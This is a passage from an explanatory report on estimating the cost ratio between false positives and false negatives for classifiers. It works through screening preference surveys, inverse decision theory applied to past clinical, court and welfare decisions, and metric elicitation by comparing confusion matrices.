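Both coefficients are normally negative. Suppose that, per 1,000 people, β_FP is −0.002 and β_FN is −0.022. Avoiding one false negative raises V by 0.022, and 11 extra false positives lower it by the same amount. The respondent would therefore accept up to 11 false positives per false negative avoided, which is a cost ratio of

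β_FN / β_FP = 0.022 / 0.002 = 11.

With these coefficients, the errors of classifier A from the earlier example give V = −1.20 and those of classifier B give V = −0.84, so the model predicts that respondents would choose B 59 per cent of the time. If respondents were less careful, both coefficients would shrink by the same factor and choices would split more evenly, but the ratio of the coefficients would still be 11.

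The coefficients in this example come from *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,018 adults in the UK. One sample of 414 was recruited mainly through a health engagement platform, and a second sample of 604 through the survey site Prolific. Each person answered nine questions that began "Imagine that you were invited to take part in screening for this cancer" and offered a choice between two screening options and no screening. The coefficient for false positives is rounded to a single digit, so the ratio could be from about 9 to 15. The study also reports how important each attribute was, and those figures imply a ratio of about 9.5 in the first sample and 12 in the second.

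Hall and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ovarian cancer with 250 women aged 40 to 80 in England and Wales. To avoid one death, the average respondent would accept 205 more false positives (95 per cent confidence interval 162 to 249) or 2.59 more false negatives (1.82 to 3.36). These figures imply that the average respondent considered one false negative as bad as about 79 false positives (205 divided by 2.59).

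The diseases differ, and so do the consequences of a false positive. Hall and colleagues told women that about 3 per cent of false positives would lead to unnecessary surgery, which should lower the ratio, not raise it. The range of numbers shown to respondents may explain more of the gap. Dennison and colleagues showed at most 500 false positives and 50 false negatives per 1,000 people, which is ten to one. Hall and colleagues showed at most 4,000 and 20 per 10,000, or 200 to one. If respondents partly judge each number against the others they have seen, Hall and colleagues' design will produce a higher ratio even if people's values are the same. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 studies with choice experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that the range of levels affects how important an attribute appears.

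Both ratios also leave out most of the harm of a missed cancer, because deaths were a separate attribute. β_FN measures how much people dislike a missed cancer when the number of deaths stays the same, so a developer who used it as the full weight on a false negative would be assuming that missed cancers don't kill anyone. In Dennison and colleagues' Prolific sample, the coefficient for a death was −0.27. If one missed cancer in ten leads to an extra death, the weight on a false negative becomes 0.022 + 0.027 = 0.049, and the ratio rises from 11 to about 25.

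### AI that reads mammograms

Several recent choice experiments are about AI in breast cancer screening. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 802 Australians aged 40 to 74. Each answered ten questions about pairs of programmes that differed in features such as what the AI did, how accurate it was, who owned it and how long results took.

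Here the researchers divided the other coefficients by the one for waiting time, which was −0.030 per day. Replacing one of the two human readers with AI had a coefficient of −0.300, so the average respondent would accept it if results came 10 days sooner. Using AI for triage, so that specialists wouldn't see the scans of women at very low risk, had a coefficient of −0.628, so results would have to come 21 days sooner. Women in Australia currently wait about two weeks, so even immediate results would not be enough to offset the use of AI for triage.

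The average also combines groups with very different views. A model that sorted respondents by their pattern of choices put 40 per cent in a group that cared most about accuracy, 42 per cent in one strongly against AI, and 18 per cent in one with more general concerns.

This experiment can't provide a cost ratio, because its only measure of accuracy was the percentage of radiologists that the AI outperformed. Pearce and colleagues chose this measure so that respondents wouldn't need to understand sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people, respectively, whom a test classifies correctly). *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2025) included both in a survey of 2,063 Australian women, who strongly preferred fewer missed cancers and also preferred fewer false positives. In early findings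 from another experiment, described in the University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI in the National Breast Screening*, false positives had little influence on choices.

The size of the ratio matters for decisions that health services now face. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compares three ways to read mammograms:

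| | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 144 | 1,761 |
| AI and a radiologist | 131 | 1,225 |
| AI alone, with a radiologist to arbitrate | 85 | 4,097 |

AI with a radiologist produces fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than two radiologists, so it is better however the two are weighted. Switching from AI with a radiologist to AI alone avoids 46 false negatives and adds 2,872 false positives, or about 62 for each false negative avoided. A health service that applied the ratio of 79 from the ovarian cancer survey would choose AI alone. One that applied 11, or even 25, would keep the radiologist. Neither survey was about breast cancer, but a planner looking for a published ratio based on public preferences could easily end up using either.

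### From the average respondent to a threshold

Suppose a survey has none of these problems and measures everyone's ratio perfectly. Sixty per cent of people have a cost ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 20. The mean ratio is 9.8, which favours classifier B, since B is better above 5. The median is 3, which favours A. Averaging their thresholds of 25 and 4.8 per cent gives 16.9 per cent, which corresponds to a ratio of 4.9 and narrowly favours A. The choice of average therefore determines which classifier is chosen, and a threshold based on the mean ratio would not suit anyone in the sample particularly well.

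Respondents in choice experiments do disagree in this way. In the ovarian cancer study, the standard deviation across women of the coefficient for each type of error was about as large as the mean. A single model fitted to everyone also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their coefficients are larger. Only one of the 28 experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed examined differences in consistency.

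Dennison and colleagues found three groups of respondents. About two thirds wanted screening almost regardless of its benefits and harms. The model estimated that they would choose it with a probability of at least 76 per cent even if it prevented no cancers and no deaths. About a quarter weighed benefits against harms, and the remaining 8 to 10 per cent had less clear priorities. A ratio fitted to the whole sample therefore depends partly on people whose choices hardly responded to the errors.

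People's survey choices can also differ from what they do. Dennison and colleagues' model used the benefits and harms of existing programmes to predict that 9 to 50 per cent of people would accept breast screening, but the actual figure in England is 70 per cent. It predicted 46 to 58 per cent for cervical screening, where the actual figure is 68 per cent, and 78 to 87 per cent for bowel screening, where it is 72 per cent. These gaps don't prove that the answers were insincere, because real invitations name the disease and come from a health service that people may trust. But a survey that underestimates breast screening attendance by at least 20 percentage points is weak evidence for a precise threshold.

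Even accurately measured preferences might not justify a policy. Dennison and colleagues conclude that policymakers must check the evidence for screening more carefully, because most of the people they invite won't. They don't treat the two thirds of people who would accept useless screening as a reason for a health service to offer it. Similarly, *Error Aversions and Due Process* treats the public's view of wrongful convictions as a departure from constitutional norms. Even if a majority considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, that doesn't show that courts should convict on a 51 per cent probability of guilt.

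The case for following the average is strongest when the respondents are the people who will bear both kinds of error. That was roughly true of the women in the ovarian cancer survey, any of whom could have a false alarm or a missed tumour. It is much less true in criminal justice, where false positives harm defendants, false negatives harm victims, and most respondents will be neither. About one in 500 adults in the United States is in jail awaiting trial, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about two of them, and an online survey would probably reach none.

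## Inferring the cost ratio from past decisions

Surveys and interviews depend on what people say about errors, but hospitals, courts and benefit offices also have records of what their staff did. Every decision to treat or release someone traded one kind of error against the other. Inverse decision theory assumes that these past decisions were roughly optimal for whoever made them, and solves for the costs of each kind of error that would make them so.

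By the threshold formula, a doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 20 per cent and nobody below it acts as if the cost ratio were 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). Real records give a range for the ratio, because no patient's risk is exactly at the threshold. If the riskiest patient she left untreated had a risk of 18 per cent and the least risky one she treated had a risk of 22 per cent, her ratio is between 3.5 and 4.6.

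### Cervical screening in reverse

Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, applied this method to precancerous lesions of the cervix. Doctors could estimate how common the lesions were and how accurate the tests were, but found it hard to set the costs of the outcomes, in both money and harm to patients. Under the standard of care, a woman with a positive smear had a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), a positive colposcopy led to a biopsy, and a positive biopsy led to treatment. The researchers assumed that this sequence was the best one and looked for the costs that would make it so.

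Each step then gives an inequality. Here is a simplified version for the biopsy. Suppose biopsies are never wrong, each one costs b in money and discomfort, and treating a healthy woman costs C. If a share h of the women with a positive colposcopy are healthy, treating all of them at once saves b per woman but adds an average cost of h × C. The biopsy is worth doing only if

h × C ≥ b.

If h is 70 per cent, C must be at least 1.4 times b. *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2004) derives the same figure of 1.4 from test accuracies in the literature and a sample of 624 women.

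All the inequalities are linear in the costs, so linear programming can find the highest or lowest value of any cost ratio consistent with them. The harm of treating a healthy woman had to be at least 0.0862 times the benefit of treating one with a lesion. In this report's terms, the cost ratio was at most 11.6 and the treatment threshold at least 7.9 per cent.

That bound holds only if the standard of care was optimal. A doctor who thinks a missed lesion is 20 times as bad as an unneeded treatment could reject the standard of care instead of her own ratio, and the calculation would not prove her wrong. The result in the 2006 paper is therefore a region of costs within which the standard of care is the best choice.

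### Why clear-cut cases reveal nothing

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many yes-or-no decisions an analyst needs to infer the cost ratio. They scale the costs so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The threshold is then c, and the cost ratio is (1 − c)/c.

Suppose officials must decide whether to quarantine travellers during an epidemic. If a perfectly accurate test has cleared a traveller, every official will let that traveller go, whether their cost ratio is 1 or 1,000. When every case is this clear, all thresholds between 0 and 1 lead to the same decisions, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c, however many decisions it observes. A decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result is more informative. If the risk of infection is 10 per cent, an official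 with a ratio of 4 lets the traveller go, while one with a ratio of 20 imposes quarantine.

The most useful cases are those close to the threshold. Let ε be the error in c that the analyst will tolerate, and suppose that at least a share p_c × ε of cases fall within ε of the threshold on each side. The estimate is close enough once the sample contains one case from each of these two bands. The chance that m decisions all miss a particular band is at most (1 − p_c × ε)^m, which is no more than exp(−m × p_c × ε). To keep the total chance of missing either band below δ, the analyst needs

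m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε).

Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the doctor's 20 per cent threshold to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, p_c is 1 and 185 decisions are enough. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the analyst needs 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that, in general, no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

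An error of 2 percentage points in the estimated threshold matters much more when the threshold is low. At a threshold of around 20 per cent, the cost ratio could be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6, but at around 5 per cent it could be anywhere from 13 to 32. Narrowing the second range to between 17 and 21 requires estimating the threshold to within half a percentage point, which takes 738 decisions even when risks are spread evenly.

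The theorem also applies to some suboptimal decision-makers, such as an emergency doctor who considers only blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the analyst knows which measurements she uses, he can calculate each patient's risk from those alone and apply the same formula. If he doesn't, he needs far more data, and halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. He also needs a technical condition to hold, which ensures that no two ways of ignoring data look too much alike.

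In all these versions the analyst knows how risk depends on the recorded facts, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true in practice. The versions also require the decision-maker to minimise expected cost, which people often don't do.

### What a Mexican anti-poverty programme valued

Analysts can apply similar reasoning to a written rule. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) studies PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos (then about 20 dollars) a month. The programme ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score.

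A household could rank highly because the policy valued its welfare more or because it would gain more from the money. Suppose a policy gives two groups the same priority, but the transfer does 30 units of good for a household in one group and 20 in the other. The policy is then treating a unit of benefit to the group that gains more as worth only two thirds as much. Björkegren and colleagues generalise this to

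value of paying a household = w × (α + β₁ × effect on consumption + β₂ × effect on sickness + β₃ × effect on schooling),

where w is the weight on that household's welfare and α is the value of making the payment whatever its effects. They fitted the weights with a random utility model, treating the ranking as a series of choices about which household should come next.

The government had randomly chosen which villages would start first, which made it possible to estimate the programme's effects. By late 1999 the programme had raised consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced sickness among young children, but had little effect on school attendance. Consumption rose most among indigenous households.

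The table gives the results for 7,767 households with children, next to the median answers from a 2023 survey of Mexican residents. The figures are logarithms, so 0 means no special priority or weight, and −0.174 means a weight of 0.84.

| | Priority in 1999 ranking | Weight implied by 1999 ranking | Weight implied by 2003 ranking | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
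| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each extra member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

The 1999 ranking put indigenous households well ahead of others, but by less than their larger gains would justify if everyone's welfare counted equally. The implied weight on their welfare was therefore lower than on that of other households, at 0.84 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). About 55 per cent of the programme's implied value came from the payment itself and 45 per cent from higher consumption. Less than 1 per cent came from health and schooling, although the policy documents emphasised both.

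The finding about indigenous households depends on how the researchers measured consumption. They used its logarithm, which measures a gain as a proportion of what a household already consumes. When they measured gains in pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than one would expect from the ranking alone.

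It is also doubtful that anybody held these values. The programme's designers built the score to approximate income poverty before the trial had measured who gained most, so they could hardly have meant to discount those gains. Björkegren and colleagues claim only that the weights are consistent with the ranking. They suggest using the weights to audit a rule, so that officials can see what values it implies and change it if they disagree. Researchers have also worked out the weights implicit in other allocation rules, including the old US policy for donated lungs.

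These weights indicate how much worse it is to miss one eligible household than another. They are not a cost ratio, because they don't indicate how many unneeded payments are worth making to avoid missing either household.

### Unusual values or mistaken beliefs

Suppose a hospital's guidelines assume a cost ratio of 9, so doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 10 per cent. Two of its doctors treat only those above 20 per cent. Dr Adams judges risk perfectly but thinks a missed case is only 4 times as bad as an unneeded treatment. Dr Brown agrees with the guidelines but underestimates every risk by half.

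| True risk | Dr Brown's estimate | Dr Adams (treats above 20%) | Dr Brown (treats above 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | No | No |
| 16% | 8% | No | No |
| 24% | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 20% | Yes | Yes |

The two doctors would make the same decision for every patient, so no number of records would be enough to tell them apart. Inverse decision theory gives both a ratio of 4. This is wrong for Dr Brown, and the error matters once a classifier starts supplying accurate risks. With a ratio of 4, the classifier leaves a patient with a 16 per cent risk untreated, as Dr Brown would have done because she underestimates risk. By her own values, leaving the patient untreated has an expected cost of 0.16 × 9 = 1.44, against 0.84 for treatment.

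*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) proves a general version of this for decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. If every recorded characteristic is allowed to affect how much a judge minds each error, some preferences and accurate beliefs will fit whatever the judge does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either.

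The decision-maker may also know things that the analyst doesn't. A doctor might treat a patient whose records suggest a 12 per cent risk because he looks so ill that she puts the risk at 40 per cent. An analyst who sees only the records could take this as evidence of a threshold below 12 per cent, and so of a ratio above 7. Court data have a related problem with missing outcomes. Only released defendants can fail to appear, so the analyst can't check the risk of those the judge jailed.

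Limited capacity can change the apparent ratio from one day to the next. If an intensive care unit admits everyone above a 10 per cent risk on a quiet night but only those above 35 per cent on a busy one, its apparent ratio falls from 9 to 1.9, even though the staff still consider a death just as bad. Staffing also partly determined Philadelphia's figure of 2.6 for probationers. Björkegren and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by using PROGRESA's ranking instead of its cutoff, since a larger budget moves the cutoff without changing the order of the ranking.

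Finally, past decisions may contain the bias that the new system is supposed to remove. In New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions, and they found evidence of racial bias. Suppose judges detain black defendants above a 10 per cent risk and white defendants above 20 per cent. The implied cost ratios are 9 and 4. If a developer estimates them separately, the objective will include the double standard. Pooling the cases instead produces a ratio between the two, which no judge applied.

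Laidlaw and Russell suggest using the same comparison as a test of fairness. Different ratios for different groups would show that the judges hold the groups to different standards of risk, but not why. Judges who cared equally about errors in both groups but thought black defendants were twice as risky as they were would produce almost the same thresholds as judges who cared unequally about those errors.

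### Assumptions that help separate them

Rambachan's remedy is to assume that some characteristics affect a judge's decisions only by changing her estimate of the risk. For example, a record of missed court dates might make her think a defendant is less likely to appear, without making her care more or less about detaining him. The remedy also relies on New York's courts assigning judges almost at random. Since different judges see similar defendants, the outcomes of people released by lenient judges can be used to bound the risk of people detained by strict judges.

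He then looks for judges who rank defendants in the wrong order. Among defendants of the same race, a judge may release a group that misses court more often than the people she detains possibly could. No cost ratio or private information can justify this. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges made such systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013, typically by reacting too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants.

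His conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption about characteristics. If a judge detains people who have missed court before partly to punish them, the test may count her values as a mistake. Even if she passes, many ratios may fit her decisions, so the test doesn't reveal hers. An official still needs a ratio to decide how much to automate. Letting an algorithm take over only the mistaken decisions at the extremes of risk never made outcomes worse than the judges' own, but replacing the judges completely could make them up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how the official weighed detention against missed court dates.

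With stronger assumptions, random assignment can yield an actual ratio. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments for American veterans. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they should have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled. The researchers' explanation is that less accurate radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often to guard against misses, but still miss more cases.

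Their model gives each radiologist a level of skill and a cost ratio. The average ratio was 6.7, with most radiologists between 5.6 and 7.9. Eliminating differences in skill would reduce variation in diagnosis rates by 39 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for differences in preferences. An analyst who assumed equal skill would have attributed all the variation to preferences. But the split depends on assumptions about the signals radiologists get from an X-ray and how they act on them. The researchers also count individual biases and outside incentives as preferences, so the average ratio could reflect a fear of lawsuits as well as a view about how bad untreated pneumonia is.

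Another approach is to collect new decisions. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, a doctor and a computer work together to find the doctor's decision rule. The method allows for noisy answers, experts who disagree and information that only one side has. It requires a doctor who is willing to teach, and the paper finds that the best way to teach the rule may differ from the way she would classify real cases. The approach therefore loses one advantage that Laidlaw and Russell see in ordinary records, that people were deciding about real cases rather than answering abstract questions they might find hard to judge.

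## Finding the cost ratio by comparing classifiers

An analyst who can question the decision-maker can choose informative cases instead of relying on whatever cases past decisions provide. In metric elicitation, a person repeatedly compares two classifiers, usually by looking at their confusion matrices, and each answer helps determine the next pair. Hiranandani and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that it needs very few comparisons if the person answers accurately, but it is much less clear whether people can do so.

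### The confusion matrices that are achievable

Everybody prefers a classifier that makes no errors, so asking stakeholders about one is pointless. The analyst first has to work out which confusion matrices are possible with her data.

Each classifier can be plotted as a point, with true positives on the horizontal axis and true negatives on the vertical axis, both as shares of all cases. In the example from the first section, 20 per cent of people are positive, so every point lies in a rectangle 0.2 wide and 0.8 high. Flagging everyone gives the bottom right corner, (0.2, 0), and flagging nobody gives the top left corner, (0, 0.8). Only a perfect classifier reaches the top right corner, (0.2, 0.8).

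The achievable points form a convex set, which means the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Classifier A is at (0.15, 0.75) and classifier B is at (0.18, 0.60). A hospital that tosses a fair coin for each patient to choose a classifier ends up halfway between them, at (0.165, 0.675). A biased coin gives the other points on the line between them.

The classifiers worth considering are on the upper boundary of this set, where getting more true positives means losing some true negatives. For a given number of flags, flagging the riskiest cases catches the most positives, so every point on this boundary comes from applying some threshold to the true risk. Hiranandani and colleagues also assume that risks vary continuously, with no gaps and no large group of people with exactly the same risk. The boundary then has no flat stretches.

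### One favourite for each cost ratio

Suppose a doctor's metric is linear, which means that she values a classifier at

w_TP × (true positives) + w_TN × (true negatives).

Each extra true positive is one fewer false negative, and each extra true negative is one fewer false positive, so her cost ratio is w_TP / w_TN.

If a doctor's ratio is 7, she would give up seven true negatives for one true positive, so the points she considers equally good lie on a straight line that falls seven units for every unit it moves to the right. Lines further up and to the right are better. Her favourite classifier is the single point where the best line that still touches the achievable set meets it. A doctor with a different ratio has lines with a different slope, so her favourite is a different point on the boundary.

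So the analyst doesn't have to ask about the ratio. She can look for the doctor's favourite classifier, read off its threshold t, and calculate the ratio as (1 − t)/t. The search is easy because the doctor likes classifiers less and less as they move away from her favourite along the boundary, in either direction. If the doctor prefers a threshold of 0.25 to one of 0.5, her favourite threshold must be below 0.5.

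### Twenty questions

Hiranandani and colleagues search over the angle of the line, but searching over thresholds from 0 to 1 is simpler. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses this simpler search. In each round, the analyst takes the two ends of the current interval and the three points that divide it into quarters. She asks the doctor to compare each neighbouring pair of thresholds, which takes four questions. If the doctor's favourite is one of the two lowest thresholds, the analyst keeps the lower half of the interval. If it is one of the two highest, she keeps the upper half, and if it is the middle one, she keeps the middle half. She stops when the interval is no wider than a chosen tolerance.

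Here is the search applied to a doctor whose true threshold is 0.125 (a cost ratio of 7), with a tolerance of 0.05. Patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so she always prefers whichever threshold is closer to her own.

| Round | Thresholds compared | Favourite | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0 or 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
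| 3 | 0, 0.063, 0.125, 0.188, 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 to 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.063, 0.094, 0.125, 0.156, 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.094 to 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.094, 0.109, 0.125, 0.141, 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.109 to 0.141 |

The first question is a tie. Per 1,000 patients, a threshold of 0 gives 500 false positives, while a threshold of 0.25 gives 281 false positives and 31 false negatives. At a cost ratio of 7, both thresholds have a total cost of 500 before rounding. Either answer leads to the same half of the interval. After five rounds and 20 questions, the interval is 0.031 wide, and the analyst reports its midpoint, 0.125. The doctor's ratio could be from 6.1 to 8.1.

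Twenty questions are more than necessary. Hiranandani notes that three per round are enough, or two if every answer is correct. With two, the analyst compares the second threshold with the third and, if the doctor prefers the third, compares the third with the fourth. This would take only eight questions in the example. The extra questions do expose some answers that contradict each other.

Each round halves the interval, so a tolerance of ε takes about 4 × log₂(1/ε) questions, with the logarithm rounded up. A tolerance of 0.01 takes 28 questions and one of 0.001 takes 40. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For example, four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16 possibilities, so finding the right one of 20 intervals takes at least five answers.

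The example in the previous section needed 185 past decisions to reach similar precision. The search needs only 20 questions because the analyst keeps moving them closer to the threshold.

### When the answers are wrong

The questions also get harder as they approach the threshold. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a person may answer wrongly only when the two options differ in value by less than some fixed amount. The error in the estimated weights is then at most proportional to the square root of that amount, plus a term for the tolerance.

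The square root arises because options near the favourite are almost equally good. In the example above, the loss per 1,000 patients at a threshold t is 4,000 × (t − 0.125)² higher than at the doctor's favourite, counting a false positive as 1. If she can't see differences smaller than 40, any threshold from 0.025 to 0.225 may look as good to her as her own, which corresponds to cost ratios from 39 down to 3.4. If she could see differences a quarter as large, the range of thresholds would only halve.

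This assumption is generous to respondents, because in a random utility model people sometimes make mistakes even when the options are far apart. The search can't recover from an early mistake. Suppose that in the first round, the doctor correctly prefers 0.25 to 0 but then says she prefers 0.5 to 0.25. The analyst keeps the interval from 0.25 to 0.75, which excludes the true threshold. Even if all her other answers are correct, the search ends at 0.266, and the analyst estimates her ratio as 2.8 when it is actually 7.

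Late mistakes do less damage than early ones but are far more common. With random errors as large as those of the doctor in the first section (s = 100), this doctor would choose 0.125 over 0.25 in the second round only 65 per cent of the time. By the fourth round, she would choose her favourite over its neighbours 51 per cent of the time. Her answers would be nearly random, yet the search would still end with an interval 0.031 wide, because the tolerance determines when the search stops and is not a margin of error. Asking some questions twice would reveal the problem, but the search never repeats a pair.

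The search can also fail because a limited number of test cases makes the estimated boundary look like a staircase, and the search can get stuck on a step. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated respondents with 28 different metrics on two real datasets, one with 569 breast cancer cases and the other with 19,020 cases. They measured weights as an angle. At a tolerance of 0.02 radians, the search failed to recover the true metric 79 per cent of the time with the smaller dataset and 57 per cent of the time with the larger one. At 0.11 radians, it failed 7 per cent of the time with the smaller dataset and never with the larger one. With a different setting of the risk model, the failure rate for the breast cancer data at 0.11 radians rose from 7 to 43 per cent.

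However, a success at 0.11 radians may not be very useful. The highest cost ratio in these simulations was 5.7, and any estimate from 3.4 to 15 would count as a success for a respondent with that ratio.

### F-beta and more than two outcomes

Some people may not have a fixed cost ratio. A common alternative to accuracy is the F-beta score,

F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP),

where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives and false positives. A higher β gives more weight to false negatives. With β = 1, classifier A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.62. With β = 2, A still scores 0.75, but B scores 0.76 and is narrowly better.

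Because the F-beta score is a ratio, the value of another true positive depends on how good the classifier already is. When β is 1, the cost ratio for judging a small change is (2 − F)/F, which is 1.7 at A and 2.2 at B. The search still works, because an F-beta score also has a single peak along the boundary. But the search finds only the cost ratio at the peak, and a person with a linear metric and that ratio would have the same favourite classifier.

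To tell them apart, Hiranandani and colleagues run a second search, this time for the person's least favourite classifier, which is on the lower boundary. Each search leaves one number undetermined. A computer then tries possible values for it, without further questions to the person, until the metrics implied by the two searches agree on many confusion matrices. In their tests on the larger dataset, the recovered metric and the true metric had different best classifiers in two of six cases.

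Nobody seems to have tried this with people. It would be a strange task, because the classifiers on the lower boundary flag the people with the lowest risk and clear those with the highest. A doctor, for example, would have to say which of two such classifiers is worse.

Having more than two outcomes increases the number of ratios to find. Philadelphia's three risk groups allow six kinds of error, and therefore five ratios. One version in Hiranandani's thesis reduces this number by using only the share of cases correctly placed in each group. It compares two groups at a time, so three groups need two searches, or 40 questions at a tolerance of 0.05. But this version counts calling a future murderer "moderate risk" as the same error as calling him "low risk", although only the first gets him any extra supervision. Another version adds penalties for treating demographic groups differently.

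### Ten people and a breast cancer task

Ali and colleagues ran the first test with human respondents. They recruited ten people, aged 25 to 28, all of whom had a graduate degree or were studying for one. Half had no knowledge of machine learning. Two had some knowledge of healthcare, five had none and three didn't answer.

The subjects took part by video call. They first read how a computer system can misdiagnose cancer, and practised reading confusion matrices. Then they saw pairs of systems, with results for 100 patients, and chose the one they would prefer their doctor to use. The software ran the search with a tolerance of 0.05, then showed the subjects 15 randomly chosen pairs to check the result, without telling them that it had moved on to this step.

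The published weights on true negatives equal the thresholds, so they are easy to convert into cost ratios. The table also shows the range of ratios left when the search stopped, assuming every answer was correct.

| Subjects | Threshold | Cost ratio | Range left | Agreement on check pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 31 | 20 to 63 | 87%, 100% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7.0 | 6.1 to 8.1 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
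| 3 | 0.141 | 6.1 | 5.4 to 7.0 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.359 | 1.8 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 87% |

The ratios run from about 1.8 to about 31. Six of the ten subjects have ratios close to 6 or 7, and the search can't really distinguish between them. The search is very imprecise for the two subjects with the highest ratios, because a tolerance that is adequate at a threshold of one third is far too wide at 3 per cent.

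In interviews afterwards, every subject said that missing a cancer was the worse error, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works, but subjects would also have found comparing easier if they had no ratio in mind and made one up as they went along. The software produces a ratio for anyone who completes the questions, including someone who always clicks the option on the left.

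The interviews suggest that some subjects were weighing the errors against each other. One tried to minimise missed cancers, but "not when very large number of false positives were there". Another said it was hard to choose when the numbers were close. Hiranandani reports that subjects seemed slower on such pairs, though nobody timed them.

Rounding may have determined the answers to some of the closest comparisons. If risks are spread evenly, the thresholds 0.109 and 0.125 differ by about 2 false negatives and 14 false positives per 1,000 patients. When results are shown per 100 patients, both systems can appear to miss the same number of cancers, so the one with fewer false positives seems to have no disadvantage. Hiranandani recommends showing results per 10,000 patients or more.

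### How much the check pairs prove

The elicited metrics correctly predicted 136 of the 150 answers to the check questions, or 91 per cent. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline for judging this figure, but Hiranandani explains how the software drew the pairs, which is enough to calculate one.

Both confusion matrices in a pair came from random points around the centre of the achievable set. If the two draws were independent, every direction from one point to the other is equally likely. In half of the pairs, then, one system has both more true positives and more true negatives, and everybody should choose it whatever their cost ratio. Two people with ratios r₁ and r₂ will disagree on a share of all pairs equal to

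|arctan(1/r₁) − arctan(1/r₂)| / 180°.

The ratios in the study ranged from 1.8, for the subject who minded missed cancers least, to 31, for the subjects who minded them most. Even so, the metric with a ratio of 1.8 would correctly predict about 85 per cent of the answers of the subjects with a ratio of 31. High agreement between a metric's predictions and a subject's answers is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right ratio.

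Some simple rules would also have done well. For a person with a ratio of 7, choosing the more accurate system is right for 80 per cent of pairs, and choosing the system that misses fewer cancers is right for 95 per cent. The elicited metrics probably do better than the accuracy rule, but there is no sign that they do better than the missed-cancer rule. The lowest score was 73 per cent, or 11 of 15 pairs. If that subject got the seven or eight easy pairs right, all four mistakes were among the seven or eight pairs that involved a tradeoff, about as many as guessing would produce.

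A better test would use pairs of classifiers that people with ratios of, say, 4 and 12 would rank differently. It would also compare the elicited ratio with the subject's own guess, as Ali and colleagues suggest, and include some people who diagnose cancer or have had it. No larger human test of metric elicitation for error costs seems to have appeared by late 2026, so support for the method still comes mostly from proofs and simulations.

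### Can people read a confusion matrix?

The ten subjects were unusually well educated and had some practice and a good display. The display came from *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020), which used the COMPAS data on reoffending to study how well lay people understand confusion matrices.

Researchers first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdworking site. In the survey, 98 per cent had trouble with terms such as "false positive". One person wasn't sure whether "positive" meant that a defendant was high risk or had reoffended. Fifty-four per cent had trouble working out which group of people was in which category, and 45 per cent confused totals with their parts, such as all positives with true positives.

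Shen and colleagues then randomly assigned 483 people to one of five displays. None of them had seen a confusion matrix before, and each answered 11 factual questions.

| Display | Average correct answers out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Standard confusion matrix | 6.65 |
| Same table with plain labels | 8.18 |
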